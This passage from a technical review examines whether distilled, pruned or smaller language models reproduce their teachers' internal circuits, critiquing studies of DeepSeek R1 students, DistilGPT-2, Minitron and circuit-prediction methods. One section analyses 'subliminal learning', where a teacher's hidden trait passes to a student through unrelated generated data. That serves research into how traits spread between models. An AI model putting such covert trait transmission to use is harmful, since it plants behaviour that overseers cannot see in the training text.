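| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Recovery averages about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but that figure includes QwQ-32B, and the four R1 students alone average 8.5%. The comparison at 32B is the most reliable because all three reasoning models of that size started from the same base model and reach similar accuracy.

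They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas training on a teacher's text adds new ones. They also acknowledge that their vectors may be bad at capturing what distillation changes. Their conclusion is compatible with the backtracking result. Both studies used the distilled Llama 8B model, and neither could produce the student's behaviour by steering its base model. The base model seems to contain a useful signal but not the mechanism that turns it into backtracking.

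*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports a related experiment on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It models activations during reasoning as switching between a few discrete states. Transplanting the reasoning model's dynamics into its base model improved the base model's results on hard problems.

### The vocabulary of reasoning without the skill

A student can also learn to sound like its teacher without matching it at solving problems. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. The teachers included DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 8B models, so some students were two steps removed from R1. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them.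 Here the correction was limited to 16 directions per weight matrix.

Across nine teacher-student pairs, the fine-tuned students averaged 22.0 hesitation words or phrases, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 words, up from 0.4 before training. Their accuracy on MATH-500 problems fell from 26.9% to 13.9%, partly because many repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

Much of the new style depended on about half of the correction's directions. Removing them cut the hesitations to 0.6 per 1,000 words and raised accuracy to 24.7%. In several combinations, however, removing random directions of the same strength worked nearly as well, so the style may not be specific to those directions.

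DeepSeek's own students are larger, trained on far more text and much better at mathematics, so their reasoning goes beyond style. But a word like "wait" in a student's output is weak evidence that the student has detected a mistake, let alone that it did so as R1 would.

### The missing comparison with R1

None of these studies compares a student's internals with those of R1. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier research on the internals of distilled models also compared each model with the one it was fine-tuned from. Such comparisons show what fine-tuning changed, but they can't show that the student inherited a mechanism from R1, because a student may find its own way to produce the same text.

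The results of Venhoff and colleagues give some reason to expect that R1 and its students work differently internally. R1 learned much of its reasoning by reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. If this worked as it did in the ORZ models, R1 mostly uses mechanisms that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had. The students started from other base models and apparently had to develop new mechanisms to imitate R1's text. This is an extrapolation, since DeepSeek-V3-Base has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest base model Venhoff and colleagues tested.

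DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so researchers could test this directly. They could look for a direction in R1's activations that precedes backtracking, check that it causes backtracking, and see whether the same kinds of sentence activate it and the corresponding direction in a student. They would have to compare what activates each direction and what effects it has, because R1 and its students have activations of different widths and the vectors can't be compared directly.

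### Subliminal learning and shared starting weights

Text can carry information about a teacher that a reader would never notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. In their experiments, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, a teacher is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of a number sequence. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in Gemma-3-4B.

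If R1's text worked like this, its students might share more of its internals than the visible reasoning could teach them. An argument about gradients shows why that is unlikely. In simplified form it has four steps:

1. The teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀. The teacher acquires a trait by one small training step on a loss L that measures how far it is from having the trait: Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀).
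2. This step also changes the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input x, by approximately J(x) Δ_T. The matrix J(x) records how each output changes with each weight.
3. The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on x. With squared error as the loss, its first small step is Δ_S = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T.
4. To first order, the student's step changes the trait loss by

∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/ε) ‖ J(x) Δ_T ‖² ≤ 0

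The student therefore cannot move away from the trait, and it moves towards the trait whenever the teacher's outputs on x have changed at all. This is true even if x has nothing to do with cats.

Shared starting weights are essential in the third step, where the same J(x) describes both models. A student with other weights has its own matrix, J_S(x), and its first step is

Δ_S = η J_S(x)ᵀ ( f_T(x) − f_S(x) )

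The difference between the outputs f_T and f_S now includes every difference that existed before the teacher acquired the trait. Reducing it on number sequences is not guaranteed to change what the student outputs about cats. If the models also differ in width, their weights don't correspond, and the product in the fourth step is undefined.

The argument covers a single small training step and exact matching of outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It also assumes that the teacher got its trait from training rather than from a prompt. So it explains how the effect can arise but doesn't predict its strength. The experiments are consistent with its assumption that teacher and student share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

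The effect may also be narrower than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA. The paper concentrates on open-weights models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results are harder to explain.

R1's students don't meet the condition, both because they started from Qwen and Llama weights and because their dimensions differ from R1's. Nor does any small model that its developer trained from fresh weights at a smaller width than the flagship's, even on text the flagship generated. A pruned model starts with some of the larger model's weights, but the argument doesn't cover it either, because removing parts of a network changes how its outputs depend on the remaining weights.

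### What text distillation supports

A distilled student can help show which steps R1 writes down and in what kinds of problems it tends to backtrack, and researchers can easily check these findings against R1's own output. The student's text is also a fair guide to R1's algorithm at the level of written steps, provided that the student really uses those steps. Researchers could test whether both models use their written steps, without examining their internals, by editing an intermediate result and seeing whether the final answer changes.

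Training a student on its teacher's text adds little to the similarity that unrelated models may already have in how they compute each reasoning step. If a feature makes the distilled Qwen 1.5B write "wait", it is reasonable to hypothesize that R1 has a similar feature, but training on R1's text is no reason to expect the same circuit. Better evidence that students inherit their teacher's computation would have to come from students that received the teacher's probabilities, its weights or both.

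## DistilGPT-2 and Minitron: inherited weights and a teacher's probabilities

Unlike R1's students, which received only text from their teacher, DistilGPT-2 and Minitron-4B started with weights from some of their teachers' layers. They then learned to match their teachers' output probabilities, much as Llama 3.2 1B and the Ministral 3 models did. Researchers have also compared the internals of DistilGPT-2 and Minitron-4B directly with those of their teachers.

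### Students that fail to match their teachers

Students trained by logit distillation often fail to reproduce even their teacher's outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separates a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, or how closely its predictions match the teacher's. The paper measures fidelity mainly as the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer.

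They worked mostly with image classifiers. LeNet-5, a very small network, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on more than 99% of handwritten digits once it had trained on enough examples. ResNet-56, a larger network, also had a teacher of the same architecture but agreed with it far less often on a harder set of photographs. A student with the teacher's architecture could in principle copy it exactly, so limited capacity can't be the main cause of the disagreement. Some students became more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if they don't copy them exactly.

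Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps with another architecture, a larger image collection and a text task. The students disagreed with their teachers even on the data used for distillation, so much of the problem is optimisation, meaning that training does not find the weights that would make a student match its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that on small datasets, students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation, but fidelity never reached 100%.

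Two networks that give different outputs for the same input must compute something differently on it, so imperfect fidelity limits how much of its teacher's mechanism a student can share. But high fidelity does little to guarantee a shared mechanism, because accurate models often agree anyway. Stanton and colleagues controlled for this baseline agreement by also measuring how well each teacher agreed with a student of a different, independently trained teacher.

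### How DistilGPT-2 continues a number sequence

DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face released in 2019, has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Its teacher, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Layers in both models have the same width and 12 attention heads. According to *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026), the student started with copies of every other layer of the teacher, then trained both to match the teacher's output probabilities (logit distillation) and to predict the next token.

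Haskins and Adams compared the two models on number sequences. Each prompt contains four rising numbers inside short phrases, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", and the model has to predict the next number. The logit difference is the correct number's logit minus the logit of the last number given. Both models can do the task, with mean logit differences of 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student.

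To find the circuits, the researchers disabled attention heads and MLPs one by one and kept those whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. Each circuit on its own preserved about 80% of its model's logit difference. Three kinds of head have the same function in both models. Numeral detection heads link each number to the ones before it, numeral mover heads carry information about the numbers to the end of the prompt, and successor heads attend to the last number and promote the next one.

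| Role | Head in GPT-2 small | Effect of disabling it | Head in DistilGPT-2 | Effect of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar member detection | Layer 1, head 5 | −28% | None found | – |
| Numeral detection | Layer 4, head 4 | −33% | Layer 2, head 4 | −88% |
| Numeral mover | Layer 7, head 11 | −42% | Layer 3, head 11 | −73% |
| Successor | Layer 9, head 1 | −35% | Layer 4, head 1 | −78% |

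Patching and probing experiments supported these roles. For example, the five tokens that the successor head promoted most included the correct next number in 87% of examples in the teacher and 97% in the student. The teacher's head also promoted the last number given in 59% of examples, but the student's did in only 4%, so the student's head is more specialised.

The student also lacks some of the teacher's parts. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in DistilGPT-2 to head 5 of layer 1 in GPT-2 small. Earlier research described that head as detecting repeated elements, although probes suggest that it mainly encodes the previous number. The teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 help compute the next number, and the student's MLP in layer 4 seems to perform both their roles. Its main directions of activation have cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 with those of the teacher's two MLPs.

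The two models therefore appear to follow the same broad steps, but the student depends more on each head. Haskins and Adams attribute this to a lack of backup heads. The percentages make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because the student starts from a lower logit difference. Converted back into logits, the drop from disabling the numeral detection head is 2.0 for the teacher and 3.3 for the student, and the drop from disabling the successor head is 2.1 and 2.9. For the mover heads, the drops are almost equal, at 2.5 and 2.7. A researcher who used DistilGPT-2 as a proxy would identify the right kinds of head but overestimate how much GPT-2 small's performance depends on any one of them.

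### Copied heads

In each of the table's three matched pairs, both heads have the same number (4, 11 and 1). In two unrelated networks with 12 heads per layer, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 1,728, so inherited weights are a more likely explanation.

The layers also fit if Hugging Face copied layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 of the teacher. Each of the student's three heads would then have begun as the teacher head that Haskins and Adams matched it with. This is an inference, because neither study lists the copied layers. Copying strictly every other layer would not produce all three pairs, but these six layers would, and they are spread evenly from the first to the last.

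This would also explain what the student lacks. The copied layers would not have included layer 1, which contains the missing detector head, or layer 8, whose MLP slightly favours the wrong answer in the teacher and has no close match in the student. Haskins and Adams suggest that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour, but the student may never have inherited it. The MLP in the student's layer 4 would have started as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9 and later taken on some of MLP 10's function.

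On this reading, the student shares particular components with its teacher at similar relative depths, and these come more from the copied weights than from the teacher's probabilities. Researchers could separate the two influences by training the same six-layer network from random weights on GPT-2 small's probabilities and checking whether the same three kinds of head appear.

### One circuit survives and another fails

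Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested the same pair on two tasks that Tigges and colleagues also used for Pythia: greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI).

On the greater-than task, where the second year has to be later than the first, the student did nearly as well as the teacher, with 87.3% accuracy against 94.0%. It gave valid years a total probability of 0.750, compared with the teacher's 0.855, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe as 87.7% of the teacher's performance. That percentage is generous because it doesn't account for chance. If the starting years were evenly spread, a model that ignored them and gave every two-digit ending the same probability would score about 0.5, or nearly 60% of the teacher's performance.

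In the teacher, head 1 of layer 9 compares the years. In the student, head 1 of layer 4 has a very similar attention pattern, with a mean correlation of r = 0.945. Haskins and Adams identified the same pair as successor heads while studying a different task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the correspondence active remapping from a late layer to an earlier one. But if the student inherited this head from layer 9, training only had to preserve it. The correlation compares where the two heads attend, not what they pass on, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the whole chain from reading the first year to producing the answer.

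On IOI, by contrast, accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student, and the mean logit difference fell from 2.94 to −0.47. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student is biased towards the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this. The most that any single layer adds to the logit difference in favour of the right name is 2.74 in the teacher and 0.017 in the student.

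They propose that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth, but say this explanation needs testing on other circuits and models. The position of the heads in the teacher can't determine whether a circuit survives, since both circuits rely on heads in layers 9 to 11. The explanation would have to depend on how many steps must happen in sequence, which they did not measure.

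They also describe most of the IOI heads as structurally absent from the student, because it has no layers 6 to 11. That follows only if layer numbers carry over from teacher to student. If the student instead inherited the six layers suggested above, it started with copies of 15 of the 26 IOI heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list, including at least one from every class. The looser matches that Haskins and Adams found on IOI also suggest that the student inherited IOI heads. Its closest equivalent of an induction head would have begun as head 10 of layer 7, and its closest equivalent of a name mover as head 2 of layer 11. The list includes both heads and puts them in those same classes.

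In that case the student inherited more than half of the circuit's heads, and training failed to keep them working together. Faumi and Sumanathilaka would also have mostly patched the wrong heads when they looked for remnants of the circuit, because they chose student heads with the same layer and head numbers as the teacher's. The failure itself is not in doubt, since both studies measured a negative logit difference.

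Broader measures showed little sign of the missing circuit. The student's perplexity on simple stories, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 11.5 to 17.6, which indicates only that the model was weaker. On the same stories, the mean CKA between layers at matching relative depths was 0.921.

### A high alignment score on a task the student cannot do

Comparing circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic *alignment score*. It first measures how much each component c of a model contributes to the task, relative to the most important one:

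I(c) = max( 0, Δℓ(base) − Δℓ(c ablated) ) / maxₖ max( 0, Δℓ(base) − Δℓ(k ablated) )

Next, it matches every head or MLP in the teacher with the most similar one in the student. For heads, the similarity S is the cosine between their average activations over all the prompts. The alignment score is then

A = (1/|M|) · Σ S(c_T, c_S) · ( 1 − | I_T(c_T) − I_S(c_S) | )

where M is the set of all matched pairs, one for each component of the teacher. A pair scores 1 if its members have identical average activations and the same relative importance.

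For GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 on IOI, the alignment score is 0.918. With it, Haskins and Adams report a mean logit difference of 1.31 across the two models and a gap of 3.70 between them. The individual values follow directly:

teacher: 1.31 + 3.70/2 = 3.16

student: 1.31 − 3.70/2 = −0.54

An appendix to their study confirms this on a smaller sample of 100 prompts, with 3.26 for the teacher and −0.29 for the student. The student therefore scores 0.918 for alignment with the teacher even though it favours the wrong name and the teacher nearly always favours the right one.

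The score stays high because it gives every component equal weight, however little it matters to the task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so the average covers 156 components. Suppose that 130 of them have almost no influence in either model and very similar average activations, so that each scores 1. Suppose that the other 26, as many as there are heads in the IOI circuit, score only 0.5. The result is

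A = (130 · 1 + 26 · 0.5) / 156 = 0.917

which is almost exactly the reported value. Even if all 26 scored zero, the average would still be 0.83. These numbers are only an illustration, because Haskins and Adams do not report the scores of individual pairs for IOI.

Another weakness of the similarity term is that it averages activations over many prompts, which removes most of the differences between prompts, including which name is repeated. Two heads can therefore have similar average activations even if only one of them transmits the information that determines the answer.

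As on IOI, the pair has a high alignment score despite different results on sequences written as words, such as "four, five, six, seven". The score is 0.940, although the mean logit difference is 3.81 for the teacher and −1.64 for the student. GPT-2 small and DistilBERT, a student of a different model with a different architecture, score 0.765 on number sequences, so 0.765 is a more realistic baseline than zero for these scores.

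Haskins and Adams argue that a gap in performance is a poor guide to internal similarity. That is reasonable for number sequences, which both models can continue. But when a student fails a task, a high score can't mean that it uses the teacher's algorithm. Haskins and Adams recommend the score mainly for choosing between students with similar accuracy. The ranking of their three model pairs stayed the same under other ways of matching components and scaling their importance, though the score for GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2 on number sequences ranged from 0.81 to 0.95.

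One remedy would be to weight each pair by its importance in the teacher:

A_w = Σ I_T(c_T) · S(c_T, c_S) · ( 1 − | I_T(c_T) − I_S(c_S) | ) / Σ I_T(c_T)

In the example above, if only the 26 circuit heads had any influence, the weighted score would be 0.5 instead of 0.917. Researchers should still check first that both models can do the task.

### Minitron: half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B

NVIDIA's Minitron models show how the same approach works at a more realistic size. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, made two models with about 4 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B:

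1. They first fine-tuned the 8B model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, because Meta's pretraining data is not public and the unadjusted model was a worse teacher on other text.
2. For the depth-pruned model, they removed 16 neighbouring layers out of 32. For the width-pruned model, they kept every layer but narrowed the residual stream and the MLPs.
3. They trained each pruned model on 94 billion tokens to match the adjusted teacher's logits, with no separate term for the actual next token.

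In tests by Sreenivas and colleagues, starting from pruned weights worked better than starting from random ones, and distillation worked better than ordinary training. An earlier report on the method, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends also matching the teacher's intermediate activations when a developer removes many layers. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only logits, so they did not directly train the depth-pruned model to compute the same way as its teacher.

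Haskins and Adams compared this depth-pruned model with the original Llama 3.1 8B. The alignment score was 0.978 on number sequences and 0.981 on short factual questions. Both models can do these tasks, and the student had the higher logit difference on number sequences (4.87 against 4.18). But only two of the teacher's 1,056 heads and MLPs lowered performance on number sequences by 20% or more when disabled. The score therefore depends mostly on components that barely affect the task. Haskins and Adams did not trace the full circuits, which are much larger here than in GPT-2 small, so the result doesn't show that the two models share an algorithm.

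Disabling a single component lowered performance on number sequences by an average of 0.84 percentage points in the teacher and 2.20 in the student. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is less robust. However, the student has half as many components, so the same total effect would give it an average of 1.68. The remaining difference is fairly small, given the uncertainty in both averages. Better evidence for their conclusion is that eight of the student's components each caused a drop of at least 20% when disabled, compared with two of the teacher's. In both models, disabling either of the first two MLPs destroyed performance completely. The other six of the student's eight components are in its last three layers.

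The loss is much larger on mathematics word problems than on number sequences. The table gives the scores that Sreenivas and colleagues report on GSM8K, a set of such problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Width-pruned 4B | Depth-pruned 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 65.3 | 60.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K, base model | 48.6 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K, after instruction tuning | 83.8 | 79.8 | 71.1 |

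In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the released depth-pruned model on answers from an unpruned model, then tested it. It solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, which is 49% of the base teacher's score. On a programming test, it reached only 34% of the teacher's score.

Part of the problem is basic arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so a failure to write out long reasoning could not affect the result. Llama 3.1 8B got 58% right. Pruning cut its accuracy to 13%, and neither distillation nor later fine-tuning restored it.

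They treat the Minitron result as suggestive evidence. The model differs from the ones in their controlled experiments in the number of layers removed, how its developers chose those layers, and the data and training that followed. It had also not been through the later stages that Sreenivas and colleagues used, which included fine-tuning on mathematics and code. After those stages, the depth-pruned model reached 85% of its teacher's GSM8K score, so the 49% figure applies to one checkpoint and is not a permanent limit.

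Higher scores after further training don't necessarily mean that the teacher's mechanism has returned, because the later training may have added a new one, as it may have in Ministral 3 3B. The high alignment score on number sequences doesn't show that the teacher's mechanism has returned either, since a model can count upwards without being able to add and subtract.

### Training a student on the teacher's circuit

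If matching outputs does not reliably transfer a mechanism, a developer can include the mechanism in the training objective. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this in *Circuit Distillation*, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and 1- and 3-billion-parameter models as students.

They chose two tasks whose circuits earlier research had already described. In *entity tracking*, the model reads where several objects are and has to name the one in a given box. In the *theory of mind* task, it reads a short story and has to say where a character believes an object is, even if someone has since moved it. They fine-tuned the teacher separately for each task.

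To match heads between models, Wadhwa and colleagues disabled each head in turn and paired student and teacher heads whose removal left performance lower by a similar amount, measured from the student's normal score. They then trained the student with the loss

L = L_task + λ · Σ ( 1 − CKA(student head, teacher head) )

where L_task rewards giving the teacher's answers, the sum covers the matched heads, and λ sets how much their similarity counts. Training changed only the circuit heads, about 11% to 15% of all heads in the student. The table compares the resulting accuracy with several alternatives. The teacher scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind.

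| What the student learned from | Parameters trained | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers | All | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's probabilities | All | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers | Circuit heads | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
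| Answers and whole attention layers | Circuit heads | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | Circuit heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | Circuit heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Adding the circuit term improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points over training the whole student on answers alone. The advantage over logit distillation was 1 to 4 points, but the reported significance tests do not cover that comparison. Pairing heads at random made the students worse than before training, so the benefit depends on which heads the method pairs.

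Higher accuracy could have other causes, so Wadhwa and colleagues also examined the 1B student on new entity-tracking prompts. Training on answers alone raised the mean CKA between matched heads from 0.37 to only 0.41, while adding the circuit term raised it to 0.71. A high value was expected because the circuit term rewarded this similarity.

Two other measurements are more informative because the loss did not target them directly. The first is how much three of the student's heads attend to the correct object, since the matching heads in the teacher fetch the answer by attending to it. The share of the student heads' attention on the object rose from 0.37 to 0.44 with training on answers alone and to 0.56 with the circuit term. The second is the rank correlation between the causal effects of matched heads in the two models, which rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and to 0.55 with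 the circuit term. This is fairly good evidence that the circuit term transferred part of the mechanism, at least on one task and in one student. The researchers did not run these internal tests on the students trained by logit distillation, so we don't know how much of the mechanism the teacher's probabilities would have transferred.

The students were probably more closely related to the teacher than the experiment required, because Meta made the only Llama 3 models of their sizes by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, before training, matched heads were hardly more alike than the unmatched control heads, whose CKA was between 0.30 and 0.35. This may be because the matching compares only the size of each head's effect, so it could have missed pairs in which one head descends from the other.

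Circuit distillation could make a small model a better proxy for a mechanism that researchers already understand, for instance so that they can run many further experiments with less compute. It can't replace the initial work on the large model, because the method starts from the teacher's circuit.

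## Llama 3 and Qwen2.5: predicting a larger model's circuits from a smaller one's

Predicting a large model's circuits from a small model's, the reverse of circuit distillation, could save researchers work on the large model. They have tried it by hand in GPT-2 and with a learned mapping in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### An early success in GPT-2

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small to explain how GPT-2 medium does a different task. They first traced IOI in GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of attention head as in the smaller model. The one active negative name mover head in GPT-2 medium works better than those in GPT-2 small because it attends to the repeated name and so lowers the score of the wrong answer. It affected the logit difference more than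 any other head.

In the new task, Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three items, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and has to name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with a colour from the list, but it chose the right one 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Its circuit for this task has three steps. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has appeared before. Content gatherer heads then carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, where it determines which colour the mover heads copy. The IOI circuit differs mainly in the middle step, where it uses S-inhibition heads to keep the mover heads from copying the wrong name. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total and share 25 of them (78%). Circuits in this model don't always overlap this much, since the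 greater-than circuit shares only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit.

Comparison with the IOI circuit also suggested why the model made so many mistakes on Colored Objects. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and so gave the movers no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

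The experimenters had to know the right answer to direct the heads, so this is not a practical repair. Part of the gain is also only weak evidence for a shared circuit. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, but a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to would help on any task if someone pointed it at the wrong answers. The S-inhibition heads provide stronger evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, even though the experimenters had not changed the movers directly. The IOI circuit predicts this response, and the prediction held in a larger model and on a different task.

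The researchers learned from GPT-2 small which kinds of head to look for in GPT-2 medium and how those heads should interact, but they had to trace the larger model to find where the heads were.

The two tasks run largely on the same heads in GPT-2 medium, but this reuse also seems to fade with size. In a preliminary look at the heads that act directly on the output, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important for each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even in XL, though, five of the ten IOI heads (four movers and one negative mover) did the same job on both tasks.

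### How Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment works

In April 2026 Shao and colleagues introduced a way to automate such predictions, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA). They tested it on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion. The tasks were IOI, addition, subtraction, a multiple-choice task and two sets of science questions. The method has five steps:

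1. *Score the small model.* Attribution patching, which Tigges and colleagues used on connections in Pythia, here scores each head and MLP. Llama 1B has 512 heads and 16 MLPs, so the result is a list s of 528 importance scores.
2. *Project the scores.* A matrix W, with one row for each component of the small model and one column for each component of the large one, converts s into predicted scores ŝ = sW. From Llama 1B to 3B, W has 528 × 700 entries.
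3. *Turn them into a mask.* A sigmoid function σ maps each predicted score to a number between 0 and 1, m(j) = σ(ŝ(j)).
4. *Intervene in the large model.* The large model processes a normal prompt and a corrupted one, and the output of each component j becomes a mixture of its two activations:

   ã(j) = m(j) · a_clean(j) + (1 − m(j)) · a_corrupted(j)

5. *Train W.* Training adjusts W to minimise

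   L = KL( P_clean ‖ P_mixed ) + λ · mean(m)

   where P_clean and P_mixed are the large model's output probabilities without and with the intervention.

The first term of the loss rewards W for preserving the components that restore the large model's normal output. The second penalizes W for preserving many components, since W could otherwise set the whole mask to 1.

To evaluate a prediction, Shao and colleagues rank the large model's components by predicted score, keep a top share of them, and measure circuit faithfulness. They repeat this for different shares and report the area under the curve. A random, untrained W gives an area of about 0.25. The area can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes does better on a task than the whole model, so a larger area doesn't always mean a closer match to the model.

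DFA still requires experiments on the large model, because W is trained on interventions in that model. For one multiple-choice test, the training data consisted of about 65,000 examples from the other five tasks. Shao and colleagues point out that training W is worthwhile only if researchers reuse it for many tasks. Training W for a flagship also requires access to the flagship's activations.

They trained W on the test task itself, on a closely related task, or on all tasks except the test task. Only the last is a demanding test of whether the small model predicts the large one. When trained on a single task, W is flexible enough to turn that task's scores into almost any mask, so it could succeed by learning about the large model alone. In a side experiment consistent with this concern, replacing W with a more flexible nonlinear network raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.50 when the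 training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 when the test task was new.

### What the multiple-choice scores mean

Shao and colleagues summarise their results by dividing the DFA score by a direct score, which they get by running attribution patching on the large model itself. This ratio gives DFA credit for what a random matrix would achieve. With a direct score of 1.02, as in Llama 8B, a random W would already "recover" 25%, and with the 0.47 of Llama 3B it would recover 53%. Subtracting the random baseline avoids this:

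recovery above chance = ( DFA − random ) / ( direct − random )

The table applies this correction to their multiple-choice results. The DFA column gives the best of the three ways of training W.

| Models | Random W | DFA | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
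| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Llama 1B to 3B reached full recovery in large part because the direct score used as the reference was low. DFA scored between 0.46 and 0.51 for all three Llama pairs, but the direct score for the 3B model was less than half that for the 8B. With a direct score of 1.02, the 1B-to-3B pair would have recovered only 30%. The multiple-choice results therefore don't show that prediction gets easier as the gap in size narrows. They are also imprecise, because the test set has only 50 questions.

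Shao and colleagues suggest that DFA sometimes beats the direct method because attribution patching works better on small models and so gives a cleaner signal. Their direct scores on this task are evidence against that explanation, since they rise with model size, from 0.42 for Llama 1B to 0.47 for 3B and 1.02 for 8B.

The reported recovery is even less meaningful for arithmetic. In Llama 3B, the direct method scored 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, no better than a random W. DFA scored 0.51 and 0.49, so the reported recoveries of nearly 200% mostly reflect how poorly the direct method did. DFA did find components that attribution patching had missed, which could be useful. It also reached 0.82 on addition with another version of the importance scores, but W was trained on subtraction, so addition was hardly a new task.

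The most convincing result is for IOI. Using scores from Llama 3B and a W not trained on IOI, DFA scored 0.57 on the 8B model, against 0.63 for the direct method. That is 84% of the possible gain over chance. The reference score is reasonable, and none of the training tasks is closely related to IOI. Using scores from Llama 1B recovered at most 24% of the possible gain on the same model. On multiple choice, however, the 1B model did slightly better than the 3B, so the larger proxy is not always better.

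### Controls and a known failure

Besides the random W, Shao and colleagues used three controls: shuffling the small model's scores, shuffling the columns of the trained W, and replacing W with a fixed matrix linking each layer to the two layers at the nearest relative depth. None scored above 0.30 on multiple choice for any Llama pair, so knowing only how deep a component sits in the small model was not enough to find its counterpart.

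In Shao and colleagues' detailed results for Qwen2.5, at least one shuffled control beat DFA on multiple choice for each of the three pairs. From 1.5B to 3B, for example, DFA scored 0.33 with the real scores and 0.38 with shuffled ones. This contradicts their statement that DFA outperforms simple baselines in all cases. It also means the recoveries of 6% to 14% are not evidence that anything carried over from the smaller Qwen models.

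The Llama models' success against the controls is also less conclusive than it looks, because the shuffling happens after training. Shuffling at that point would spoil the mask whether W had learned a real correspondence between the two models or had learned the mask entirely from the large one. A stricter control would shuffle the small model's scores before training, in a different order for each task. If W still did well on a new task, it would have learned which parts of the large model matter for most tasks, without information from the small model.

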